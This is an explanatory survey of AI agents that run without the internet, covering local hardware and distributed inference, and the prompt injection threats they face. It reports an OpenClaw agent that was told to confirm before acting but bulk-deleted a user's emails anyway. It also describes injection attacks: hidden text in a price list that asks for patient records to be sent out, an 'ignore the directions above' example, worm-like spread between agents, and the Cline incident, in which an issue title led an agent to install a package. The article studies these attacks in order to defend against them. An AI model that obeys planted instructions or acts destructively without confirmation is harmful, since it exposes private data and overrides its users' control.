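# AI agents that run without the public internet and are built to resist prompt injection

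## What these agents are and what threatens them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and calls tools to complete a task. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes some text and produces text that is likely to follow. A tool is a function that the program offers the model, such as reading a file, sending a message or placing an order. Usually the model runs in a company's data centre and the agent reaches it over the internet, so the agent stops working if the connection fails. Some engineers and researchers want agents that keep working without that connection, on the user's own hardware or on machines that belong to many people, and that do little harm when somebody gives them hostile text. No established system combines everything such an agent would need, and the parts exist mostly in separate products and research papers.

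A rural clinic with a poor connection to the outside world might run such an assistant on a laptop. The assistant would read suppliers' documents and messages from other clinics, keep the stock list and patient records, order medicines, and create on-screen forms for the staff to fill in. The staff would like to hand over these jobs because they are dull, but doing so gives one program access to private records, money and text written by strangers.

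### How the loop works

People argued for years over what counts as an agent. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) recalls collecting 211 definitions on Twitter before settling on a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, prefers to define an agent more loosely, as a system that does work for you independently. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, still describes the definition as unsettled. Willison's definition is the most useful of these for security because it shows where text enters the system.

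In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and the clinic's assistant would work in much the same way. Suppose a nurse types a request to order whatever will run out this month. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools with their descriptions, some facts about the machine, and finally the nurse's request. It converts this text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new tokens from them. The new tokens form either a message to the nurse or a request for a tool call, such as reading the stock list.

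Because the model cannot open the file itself, the harness opens it, adds the contents to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model may then call a tool to fetch a supplier's price list, which the harness also adds to the prompt, and then another to place an order. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the nurse instead of another tool call.

Bolin notes that one request can set off hundreds of tool calls. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so a document the agent reads at the third step is normally still there at the thirtieth. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle in one run, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when the conversation grows too long. Some agents also save notes from one task and load them into later ones, so a document can influence work that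 starts long after the agent read it.

Users can point Codex at any server that accepts requests in the format it uses, so its agent loop can run without the internet as long as it can reach a model and its tools work locally.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The nurse may tell the assistant what to do, while the supplier's price list should only provide prices. The list is untrusted text, meaning anything the model reads that neither the user nor the system's builder wrote. But the model receives the nurse's request and the price list as one sequence of tokens.

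The harness gives each piece of text a role to mark who wrote it. Bolin lists the roles, in decreasing priority, as system, developer, user and assistant. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes another role for tool results, whose content the model should use but never obey. But these markers are just more tokens in the same sequence. The model learns to give them weight during training, and nothing inside it forces it to do so.

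Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Suppose a price list the agent reads contains a line, in white letters on a white page, saying that every order must begin with sending a copy of the patient list to a certain address. If the model generates the matching tool call, a simple harness will carry it out like any other well-formed request.

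Engineers have solved the same problem in other technologies. Telephone networks once carried control signals and voices on one channel, so a caller could control the switch by whistling. A new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, ended this by moving the commands to a separate channel (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*). In SQL injection, which exploits a similar flaw in databases, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never executes the data.

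Language models have no equivalent of the fix that protects databases from SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this makes comparing the two attacks dangerous. He says a model only ever predicts the next token and has no internal line between instructions and data. He prefers an older idea from computer security, the "confused deputy", which is a program that has authority and is tricked into using it by someone who doesn't. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection.

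Ye and colleagues offer some evidence of how a model distinguishes roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker was in force. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. The classifier put the model's own reasoning in the reasoning role with an average probability of 85%, or 83% when they removed all the markers. When they marked the whole conversation as the user's words, the style of the reasoning outweighed its label, and the classifier still gave the reasoning role an average probability of 85% and the user role 2%.

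A classifier of this kind detects role confusion in the model's activity, but this does not prove that the confusion causes the model's behaviour. The team's other result makes a causal link more plausible. Across 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the least measured role confusion and 70% of the time in the group with the most.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model could not do its job properly if it ignored every instruction in the material it reads. An agent learns to use a tool from its documentation, which consists of instructions somebody else wrote. An agent summarising one bug report may find that the report depends on another and sensibly read both. At the clinic, the assistant ought to follow a supplier's note that insulin orders must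 go on a separate form, even though the note is untrusted text. The paper distinguishes such instructions from attacks by where the text came from and how much it changes the task. A model that receives only a stream of tokens is badly placed to judge where the text came from.

### Origin of the term

Prompt injection was known before it had a name. According to ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, Jon Cefalu reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. On 11 September that year, Riley Goodside posted an example in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions above and output a joke phrase instead. The model output the phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain a trick.

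The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection. Developers were already building products by joining their own instructions and a customer's text into one string. Willison hoped for an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had both slots and was still vulnerable. By April 2023, Willison had come to think that really separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

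In Goodside's example, the person typing was also the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described a more worrying version, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never touches the system but plants text in material it will later read. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They also observed that an offline model is exposed if it retrieves personal files or documentation, as the clinic's assistant does, because someone can tamper with those files first.

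### What an attacker could want from the clinic

The patient records are the most obvious target. An agent that can both read records and send messages is already capable of exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from a stranger that contains hidden instructions for the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

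An attacker might instead want to change an order's quantity, its delivery address or the account that receives the payment. This doesn't require leaking data, so a defence that checks only for leaks would miss it.

An attacker can mislead the staff without getting the assistant to call a tool. Greshake and colleagues list false summaries as a threat and note that people tend to trust a model's confident tone. If a summary of a recall notice leaves out one batch number, it could do more harm than a stolen file. Limiting the assistant's tools would not prevent this, because the harm comes from the message the nurse reads.

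The last aim is to spread to other clinics. If the assistant both reads and writes messages, an injection can instruct it to copy the injection into the next message, which Greshake and colleagues compare to a computer worm. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can pass an attacker's instructions to others that trust it. It also describes how a document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later.

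Krebs on Security (2026) describes a prompt injection attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers had set up an agent to sort incoming problem reports. On 28 January an attacker opened a report whose title contained an instruction to install a particular package. The attacker then exploited several other security weaknesses to get the malicious package into an official update, which installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

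The harm an injection can cause depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to do. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same text could have little effect on an agent with narrow permissions but cause a serious leak from one with broad access to files and passwords. David C advises builders to assume the worst case, that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

Agents also do damage without an attacker. Summer Yue, a director of safety at Meta, told her copy of OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk anyway. An instruction in the prompt influences a model but does not guarantee that it will comply, even when the instruction comes from the user.

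### Four degrees of independence from the internet

"Offline" covers several arrangements that differ in how text reaches the agent and in who else must be trusted. In the table, a peer is another machine or agent on a network with no central server.

| Arrangement | How data gets in and out | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | By hand only | A courier brings price lists on a memory stick and takes the orders away |
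| Local with occasional connection | Over the internet, when there is a line | The laptop works all week and sends its orders when the line comes up |
| Local network of peers | Directly between nearby machines | Clinics in one valley exchange stock lists over a radio link |
| Computation spread over many owners | Over whatever network joins the machines | Machines in several clinics and homes each run part of a larger model |

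People use "air-gapped" loosely, so the strict meaning in the first row matters. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) responds to one definition under discussion in the industry forum for web certificates. That definition requires that the two systems have no physical or wireless connection and that data moves between them only manually, under human control. A laptop that automatically sends its orders whenever it connects does not meet this definition, even if it rarely connects.

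Secrecy is the usual reason for an air gap, though not the only one. Trend Micro's *A Look at the Threats to Air-Gapped Systems* distinguishes between critical systems that owners disconnect for security and systems that stay offline because of cost or poor connectivity. The clinic is in the second group.

Local systems with an occasional connection suit remote sites and places with frequent outages, and large vendors now sell them. In *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, Phillips (2026) announced products for connected, intermittently connected and fully disconnected sites, and said qualified customers could run large models on their own hardware at the disconnected ones. The products are intended for governments and regulated industries that do classified work or must keep operating through a crisis. The announcement is Microsoft's own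 and contains no test results. Customers would still depend on Microsoft for software and updates, so the products offer continuity and control over data more than independence from a provider.

An agent can run locally without being isolated. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, but according to Krebs on Security, it is most useful when it can manage the user's inbox, browse the web and connect to chat services, all of which bring in text from strangers.

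A peer-to-peer network is useful when the outside connection fails but the links between neighbours still work. One clinic can then find out that another has spare antibiotics without asking a distant server. Spreading the computation across machines with many owners could also let people use a model that none of them could run alone, with no single company able to withdraw it or raise the price. But those machines still need a network, often the public internet, and some of the computation runs on other people's hardware, so a clinic that wanted secrecy above all would be better off with a smaller model on its own laptop.

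### Two meanings of "resilient"

People call a system resilient if it survives lost connections or if it survives hostile input, but a design can do one without the other. Phillips writes at length about lost connections and does not mention prompt injection. A clinic with only that kind of resilience could keep ordering medicines through a month without internet, but a malicious instruction in a price list could make it order the wrong ones the whole time. To resist hostile input, David C mainly advises using ordinary code outside the model to restrict what the system can do, and keeping logs that would reveal an attack. An agent built this way might well refuse to place such an order, but if its model ran in a distant data centre, it would still stop working when the connection failed.

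## Running the model and its memory on local hardware

The clinic's assistant can work through a month without internet only if everything its loop depends on is on the laptop. It first needs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A program called an inference server loads the model and runs it when other programs, such as the harness, send prompts. Documents stored on the disk replace some of what the agent would otherwise look up online. In *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI*, Roumeliotis and Sapkota (2026) argue that an agent needs both a server such as Ollama and a harness such as OpenClaw.

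### Fitting the model into memory

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training sets, and a computer needs all of them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. The space they take up is easy to estimate:

memory for weights (bytes) = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with 35 billion parameters needs 70 GB of memory and one with 122 billion needs 244 GB, which is more than almost any laptop has. People therefore round the weights to fewer bits, a step called quantization. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and each small group of weights shares a scale factor that sets the range those values cover. The smaller model then needs 17.5 GB, which leaves 6.5 GB free on a 24 GB machine. The larger one needs 61 GB, which is too much for that machine but leaves 67 GB free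 on one with 128 GB.

Real "4-bit" files are larger than this because they keep the more sensitive weights at higher precision. *Qwen3.6-27B* (Willison, 2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter model at 55.6 GB unquantized, close to the formula's 54 GB. The 4-bit version Willison ran takes 16.8 GB instead of the formula's 13.5 GB, or about 5 bits per weight. At that rate, the 35-billion-parameter model would take about 22 GB and barely fit on the smaller machine.

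Rounding reduces accuracy only slightly if engineers choose carefully which weights to round hardest. Meta's Muse Glimmer team (2026) tested this in *Muse Glimmer 30B* on a model they built for machines with 24 or 32 GB of memory. Across 15 sets of tasks, the model averaged 75.7% at 16 bits, 75.6% in a version that mixes 4, 5 and 6 bits, and 74.8% in a smaller version for 24 GB machines. These are the developer's own figures, and an average can hide a bigger loss on one kind of task.

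Most of the remaining memory goes to the key-value cache, where the server keeps intermediate results for every token so far to avoid computing them again. Its size grows with the length of the text:

cache (bytes) = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the model stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, and uses them when it looks back at that token. Heads are parts of a layer that look back at tokens in parallel.

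Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, is a useful example because the Qwen team publishes its dimensions. Only 16 of its 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the conversation, each with 4 key-value heads of 256 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 65,536 bytes of cache. A conversation of 8,192 tokens needs about half a gigabyte, but the model's full context of 262,144 tokens needs 17 GB, as much as the 4-bit weights. If all 64 layers kept such a cache, the full context would need 69 GB.

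Muse Glimmer instead saves memory by limiting about two thirds of its layers to the last 2,048 tokens and using only 2 key-value heads of 128 numbers in each layer. By the same formula, a context of 131,072 tokens needs a cache of about 2.4 GB. Tool results accumulate in the prompt, so on a small machine the cache can limit the length of the agent's tasks.

### How fast the model can answer

To generate a token, the processor has to read the weights it uses from memory, and on most personal machines this takes longer than the arithmetic. That gives a rough upper limit on speed:

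tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from Nvidia with 128 GB of memory, can read from that memory at 273 GB per second, according to Willison (2025). A model that reads 17 GB of weights for each token could therefore generate at most 16 tokens a second on it. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has about 12 times the bandwidth, which is one reason hosted models feel faster. Reading a prompt depends more on the processor's arithmetic speed, because the processor can handle many tokens at once.

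A mixture-of-experts model saves time by reading only some of its weights for each token, whereas a dense model reads all of them. Many of its layers contain a set of small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B has 256 experts to choose from and uses 8, plus one that is always on. As *Pushing Qwen3.5-122B from 28.3 to 51 tok per second* (2026) explains, it therefore uses only 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters per token. The smaller Qwen3.5 35B uses about 3 billion. All the experts still have to be in memory, since the next token may need different ones.

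Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, measured both models on his own machines and reported the results in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026). The table compares his results with the values the formulas give if each weight takes exactly 4 bits.

| | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 17.5 GB | 61 GB |
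| Weights read per token | 1.5 GB | 5 GB |
| Upper limit on the DGX Spark | 182 tokens/s | 55 tokens/s |
| Measured on the DGX Spark, 128 GB | 60 tokens/s | 22 tokens/s |
| Measured on an AMD laptop, 128 GB | 51 tokens/s | 18 tokens/s |
| Measured on an Nvidia 5090 laptop, 24 GB | 90 tokens/s | Did not fit |

The memory formula correctly predicts which models fit, but the speeds on the Spark are less than half the limit. Part of the shortfall comes from the extra bits in real files and from reading the cache, which the simple formula ignores. Software also affects speed. *Pushing Qwen3.5-122B* describes adjustments that raised the larger model's speed from 28.3 to 51 tokens a second on a single Spark, and the smaller model's to 112.

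Some of that gain came from speculative decoding, in which a mechanism that needs little compute predicts the next few tokens and the full model checks them together. Reading the weights once can then produce several tokens, so the limit in the formula no longer strictly applies.

Buterin finds anything slower than 50 tokens a second too annoying to use, and neither machine that can hold the 122-billion-parameter model runs it that fast. More memory lets a computer run larger models but does not make them run faster. The laptop with the least memory was the fastest machine.

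It isn't obvious whether a dense model or a mixture of experts suits a laptop better. Meta's team compared designs that would fit in 32 GB and found that dense ones used training compute 2 to 2.5 times more efficiently. But *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 36 billion on the same data. The mixture used about one seventh as many parameters per token and scored within a few points of the dense model on every test. A clinic whose staff are waiting for answers might reasonably accept that loss to get them faster.

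### The server and the harness

Buterin uses the inference server llama-server, which accepts requests at an address on the same computer. Software written for hosted models, such as Codex, can usually send its requests there instead, and he found that this worked even with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Llama-server could also fit the 35-billion-parameter model on his 24 GB graphics card, while Ollama, another server, could not.

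Many harnesses are designed for large hosted models and begin every prompt with pages of standing instructions. A small local model has less room for these. *Mingbird* (2026) presents a harness designed for small models from the start, and Willison chose one called Pi for his local tests because its standing instructions are short. Buterin also uses Pi.

Small models also make more basic mistakes. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a comparison of five harnesses on models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, notes that badly formatted tool calls are the main kind of failure in small-model runs. If the clinic's model leaves out a bracket or misnames a field, the harness cannot carry out the call. Constrained decoding prevents these errors by making the server reject any token that would break the required format. But it does not check whether the order is for the right medicine, and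 forcing a model into a strict format can make its answers worse.

Models can also fail by getting stuck in loops. The K2 Team found that long training on extended tasks made their small models prone to this, and added another training stage to reduce it. An unattended agent with this problem could run all night and get nothing done, so it is sensible to limit the number of steps it can take.

### Searching stored documents

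A model that fits on a laptop holds fewer facts than a large one, and none newer than its training. Stored documents help with both problems. Buterin keeps downloaded material in a folder called "world_knowledge", which the agent learns about from a file of standing instructions. He imagines answering as many questions as possible by searching a terabyte of such material, partly to work during flights and partly to reveal less about himself to search engines.

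An agent can search a folder like this for exact words, or it can use a vector database to search by meaning. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. The harness converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and adds them to the prompt. A nurse who asks about "medicine for a fever" could then find a page that mentions only paracetamol. *Disconnected but resilient* (Meyer and Larmanjat, 2026), a design article from Google Cloud, suggests two such databases that run locally, SQLite-vec and ChromaDB.

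Project Nomad is free software for people who don't want to assemble such a system themselves. It puts an offline copy of Wikipedia, maps and educational courses on one computer, along with a local model that can search documents the user adds.

A search that returns three relevant paragraphs will usually serve the clinic better than one that returns the whole formulary. Longer passages take up more cache, and *Mingbird* cites several studies in which models did worse as their prompts grew longer.

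Stored documents also go out of date without any visible sign. If the assistant answers from a price list saved in March, it should give the date along with the price.

### Which tasks local models can do

Buterin got mixed results from Qwen3.5 35B in April 2026. The model wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake, each on the first attempt. He considers laptop models good enough for transcription, summarising, translation and checking grammar. To compare research tools, he gave the same question to Pi with a basic search tool and to Local Deep Research, a program built for research, and a language model judged Pi's answer better. A single question with an automated judge is weak evidence about research in general.

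The model failed on less familiar tasks. He asked it for specialised cryptography in Vyper, a programming language for Ethereum, and it kept making mistakes that it couldn't fix. He tried to write the code by hand, gave up and sent the problem to Claude, which solved it at once. In another test, the agent worked out on its own how to read a file but gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km instead of 2,768 km. He concludes that this model on a laptop is not powerful enough to improve a program unsupervised, and he still uses hosted models for difficult work.

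Local models improved considerably over the following months. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, tested Alibaba's August release on a MacBook Pro and a DGX Spark, using a 17 GB model file. With Pi, the model read a large project's code and correctly explained how its login system worked. It then wrote and tested a program to convert the session record into a readable document.

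The newer model is slower, however. It is dense, and Willison got 15 to 30 tokens a second, well below the speed Buterin considers tolerable. Speculative decoding made it about 72% faster on the Spark. The model also generates a lot of reasoning before it answers. At the default setting, it took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, using 22,276 tokens for reasoning and 3,223 for the drawing. With reasoning turned off, it took just over two minutes and the drawing was worse.

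The blog Pedal Assist Coding reports a similar problem on a Mac with 64 GB of memory, where Qwen 3.8 took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet on some jobs. The nurse notices how long the whole task takes, so tokens per second can be a misleading measure.

### The gap to hosted models

The most recent broad comparison is in the K2 Team's November 2026 report. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests whether an agent can complete technical jobs by typing commands, often over dozens of steps. τ³-Banking covers customer service at a bank, and AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions. All scores are percentages, and a dash marks a score missing from the comparison.

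| Model | Where it runs | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ³-Banking | AA-Omniscience, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | Small laptop | 39.7 | 17.7 | – |
| K2-Horizon 7B | Laptop | 44.6 | 25.8 | – |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Machine with 24 or 32 GB | 51.7 | 23.5 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Machine with 24 or 32 GB | 79.8 | 48.0 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Hosted by OpenAI | 80.9 | 31.1 | 42.7 |
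| Claude Sonnet 5 | Hosted by Anthropic | 80.5 | 37.3 | 40.1 |

The best laptop model matches or beats these two hosted models at using tools but is far behind them at recalling facts. This suggests that a disconnected agent should look up facts in stored documents and use the model mainly to decide what to do with them.

The table probably makes local models look better than they are. It leaves out the strongest hosted models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Willison (2026) counts among the frontier models. Qwen3.8 earned its scores at its highest reasoning setting, which took 21 minutes to draw a pelican. The results also depend on the test conditions, and Qwen itself reports only 73.0 for the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. None of these tests measures resistance to prompt injection.

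Qwen reports that its model scored 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, against 53.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier hosted model from Anthropic. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing the other models but used Anthropic's published score for Opus.

Newer training can matter more than size. *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* lists Qwen3.5 122B at 49.4% on version 2.0 of the terminal test. The 27-billion-parameter model that followed scores far higher and needs less than a third of the memory, though the comparison is rough because its score is from version 2.1. A clinic that bought a 128 GB machine to run the older model would now do better with the smaller one.

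Models that run on phones are further behind. The K2 Team built one with 0.9 billion parameters, which would take up about half a gigabyte at 4 bits per parameter. It does well for its size in programming and mathematics, but it trails a model twice as large at calling functions, the ability an agent depends on most.

Local models also struggle with long tasks. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30 tasks of increasing difficulty, from following simple instructions to long plans with constraints that the model had to keep track of throughout. The best open-weight model matched GPT-5 overall but did worse on the long plans, where neither was very reliable. Newer open-weight and OpenAI models have since come out, so the exact gap is out of date. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that deep searches needed more context than its models of 8 and 30 billion parameters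 could hold.

### When the link drops

A clinic with an occasional connection could use a hosted model while the line is up and a local one when it fails. This is a form of graceful degradation, in which a system loses some ability at each failure but keeps working. Meyer and Larmanjat recommend it in a March 2026 article. Their agent uses Google's hosted Gemini for difficult reasoning and switches automatically to Gemma, a smaller Google model on the device, while keeping the current context. The article is a vendor's proposal for its own products and includes no test results.

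The harness holds the conversation as text, so it can send it to either the hosted or the local model. The local model can't use the hosted model's cache, so the local machine has to process the whole prompt again. If the local model has a shorter context window, the harness must also cut part of the conversation. It should keep the nurse's request, any limits she set, and a record of what the agent has already done. Without that record, the local model might repeat an insulin order that the hosted model sent just before the connection failed. If no confirmation arrived, the harness should mark the order as uncertain and check with the supplier later.

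A solar telescope in China has a more detailed version of this design. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes how the telescope's control system tests its connection to a hosted model and stops relying on that model after three failures in a row, within 60 seconds. The agents that watch the instruments then produce plain data summaries without any model. A local Qwen3.6 27B is supposed to take over the decisions, with the telescope's older rule-based program as the next fallback and a human observer as the last resort. However, the station doesn't yet have the hardware to benchmark the local model, so the step most relevant to the clinic is unproven. The system also switches back to the hosted model after a single successful call, so an unreliable connection could make it change models repeatedly.

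Some designs divide the work between a hosted model and a local one from the start, rather than only after a failure. In *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026), a hosted model writes a program from the user's request and never receives the data. The program runs locally and calls a small local model to interpret things such as the meaning of a message. Adding the local model raised success rates by 2.2 to 14.9 percentage points. The clinic could save such a program for its monthly order and run it offline, but it would still need a connection to get a program for a new kind of task.

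The simplest fallback uses no model. *Wactorz* (2026), a system for running agents on small devices, has a mode in which hand-written agents and the control screen keep working without a model. *Less Is More* (2026) applies the same principle to a mobile word game, which shows prewritten hints if its model fails. With such a fallback, staff at the clinic could always open the stock list and fill in an order form themselves.

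When the agent switches to a weaker model, it should tell people. *MeshHeal* (2026) simulates a network in which two agents change to a weaker model halfway through 504 tasks but go on advertising the same abilities. Other agents, or a nurse, could keep giving such an agent work that it can no longer do well.

The weaker agent should also turn some work down. It could still summarise a letter or draft an order from the stock list, but it should refuse to reorganise the year's purchasing in one go, or to give a drug dose from memory when it can't find the dose in a stored document. It should postpone anything that depends on today's prices or recall notices until the connection returns. The harness, not the prompt, has to enforce the most important of these limits. Meyer and Larmanjat propose fixed checks between the model and its tools, and the telescope's software checks every command before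 carrying it out, whichever model produced it.

Missing data needs the same care. Meyer and Larmanjat want an agent to recognise when a sensor has stopped reporting instead of inventing a reading. If the thermometer in the vaccine fridge stopped at 4°C on Tuesday, the prompt should include a note that there has been no reading since then. A poorly designed search tool might also return an empty list both when it finds no recall notices and when it fails to run, a difference that matters to a nurse.

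Some models are much better than others at admitting that they don't know. The K2 Team's figures for AA-Omniscience include how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Qwen3.8 27B did so about 70% of the time and Muse Glimmer 18%. Based on these rates and their scores for correct answers, Qwen3.8 answered roughly 26% of all the questions wrongly and Muse Glimmer roughly 60%, even though Muse Glimmer got more of them right. Qwen3.8 would be the safer of the two for a clinic that cannot check answers online.

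## Spreading computation and data over machines with many owners

Several laptops together can hold a larger model than any one of them could alone. Suppose five clinics each own a laptop with 24 GB of memory. Qwen3.5 122B needs 61 GB for its weights, so four of the laptops could hold it together. Every answer would then depend on the links between those clinics and on whoever runs each laptop.

### Dividing a model by layers

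A language model passes each token through a stack of layers in a fixed order, and each layer needs only the output of the one before. Engineers can therefore put consecutive groups of layers on different machines, which they call pipeline parallelism. Suppose the model has 48 layers and the nurse's laptop and three neighbours' machines hold 12 each. They produce one token as follows:

1. The laptop looks up the list of numbers that represents the latest token and runs it through layers 1 to 12.
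2. It sends the resulting list to the second machine, which runs layers 13 to 24 and sends its own result to the third, and so on.
3. The fourth machine runs layers 37 to 48 and sends the final list back to the laptop.
4. The laptop converts this list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one and starts again.

Each machine keeps the key-value cache for its own layers, so only the newest token has to travel. But the laptop can't start on the next token until it knows this one. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) contrasts this with training, where engineers keep all the machines busy by sending many small batches through the chain. For a single reply, the delays add up:

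tokens per second ≤ 1 ÷ (total delay of the links + total computing time)

In this example each token crosses four links. If each link takes 50 ms, the network adds 200 ms per token, which limits the nurse to five tokens a second however fast the machines are. Buterin's figure of 22 tokens a second for Qwen3.5 122B on one DGX Spark works out to about 45 ms of computing per token, and adding that would lower the rate to about four tokens a second. Even at five tokens a second, the pelican drawing that took Qwen 3.8 27B 21 minutes would take 85 minutes.

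Links with a 1 ms delay, as on a good local network, would add only 4 ms per token. Splitting the model still wouldn't produce a single reply faster than one machine with enough memory could, because the machines work one after another.

More bandwidth doesn't help much with generation, since the lists are small. In LLaMA-30B, an older model from Meta, each token's list is about 13 KB and crosses a 20 Mbit/s connection in only 5 ms. Bandwidth matters more when the model reads a long document. The lists for 8,000 tokens come to about 106 MB, which would take 43 seconds to cross the same connection.

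### Petals and its successors

*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) showed that volunteers could together run BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, over the internet. At 16 bits per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 GB, enough to fill 44 graphics cards with 8 GB each. Rounding the weights to 8 bits halved the number of cards needed. A user's machine finds the others through a distributed hash table, a directory that the peers store among themselves instead of on a central server. Each peer lists the layers it holds, and the user's machine looks for the fastest chain of peers that covers the whole model.

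On 14 servers in Europe and North America, Petals generated 0.83 tokens a second. The team calculated that a single graphics card repeatedly loading the weights from ordinary memory could generate at most 0.18. In a test with 12 simulated servers, cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s did not change the speed of 1.24 tokens a second, but raising the round-trip delay from under 5 ms to 100 ms reduced it to 0.57.

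BloomBee, which extends Petals, is a more recent attempt to deal with slow links. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran LLaMA-30B on three graphics cards in California, New Jersey and Canada and got 108 tokens a second. That is the total for 32 replies generated together, so each reply advances at only about 3.4 tokens a second. Generating them together means that while one machine works on some of the replies, the others can work on the rest.

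The table compares this with Petals and with Helix, another system for scattered machines. Chen and colleagues ran both systems on the same three sites. The last column is the total divided by the number of replies.

| System | Model | Replies at once | Total tokens/s | Tokens/s per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 14 servers on two continents | BLOOM, 176B | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Helix, three sites | LLaMA, 30B | 32 | 66 | 2.1 |
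| Petals, three sites | LLaMA, 30B | 32 | 89 | 2.8 |
| BloomBee, three sites | LLaMA, 30B | 32 | 108 | 3.4 |

Chen and colleagues say they aim for high total output rather than short delays, and they suggest uses such as processing large sets of documents. The clinics could summarise a year of supplier letters overnight this way. A nurse waiting for an answer would do better with a 27-billion-parameter model on one laptop, which Willison ran at 15 to 30 tokens a second.

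Speculative decoding speeds up a single machine but can slow down a chain of machines, because the data for every proposed token has to cross every link. With 32 replies at once, BloomBee's version raised total throughput from 104 to 117 tokens a second on a 45 Gbit/s network but lowered it from 95 to 75 at 250 Mbit/s. According to the team's formula, speculation needs more bandwidth as the number of replies grows, so it might still help a nurse waiting for just one.

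*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that prefers short chains of machines and keeps each chain within one region. In a test running Qwen3-32B on seven gaming cards, with an average delay of 10 ms between machines, it completed up to 0.40 requests a second, against 0.11 for an earlier system, HexGen. The paper also reports an average delay of 37.6 ms in one test. It defines this as the time to complete a request, but 37.6 ms is far too short for a whole reply. If the figure is really the time per token, one reply would advance at about 27 tokens a second, which would be quite usable.

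The paper calls its machines volunteer nodes, but the team set them up in several data centres. Home connections would probably be slower and less reliable. No common test covers all these systems, and their models and hardware differ too much for a ranking.

The clinics could also share a machine without splitting the model. If one of them bought a computer with 128 GB, the others could send it whole requests, and the network delay would occur once per reply instead of once per token. This is much simpler, but the computer's owner could see every prompt, and all the clinics would lose the model if the computer broke.

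### When a peer leaves

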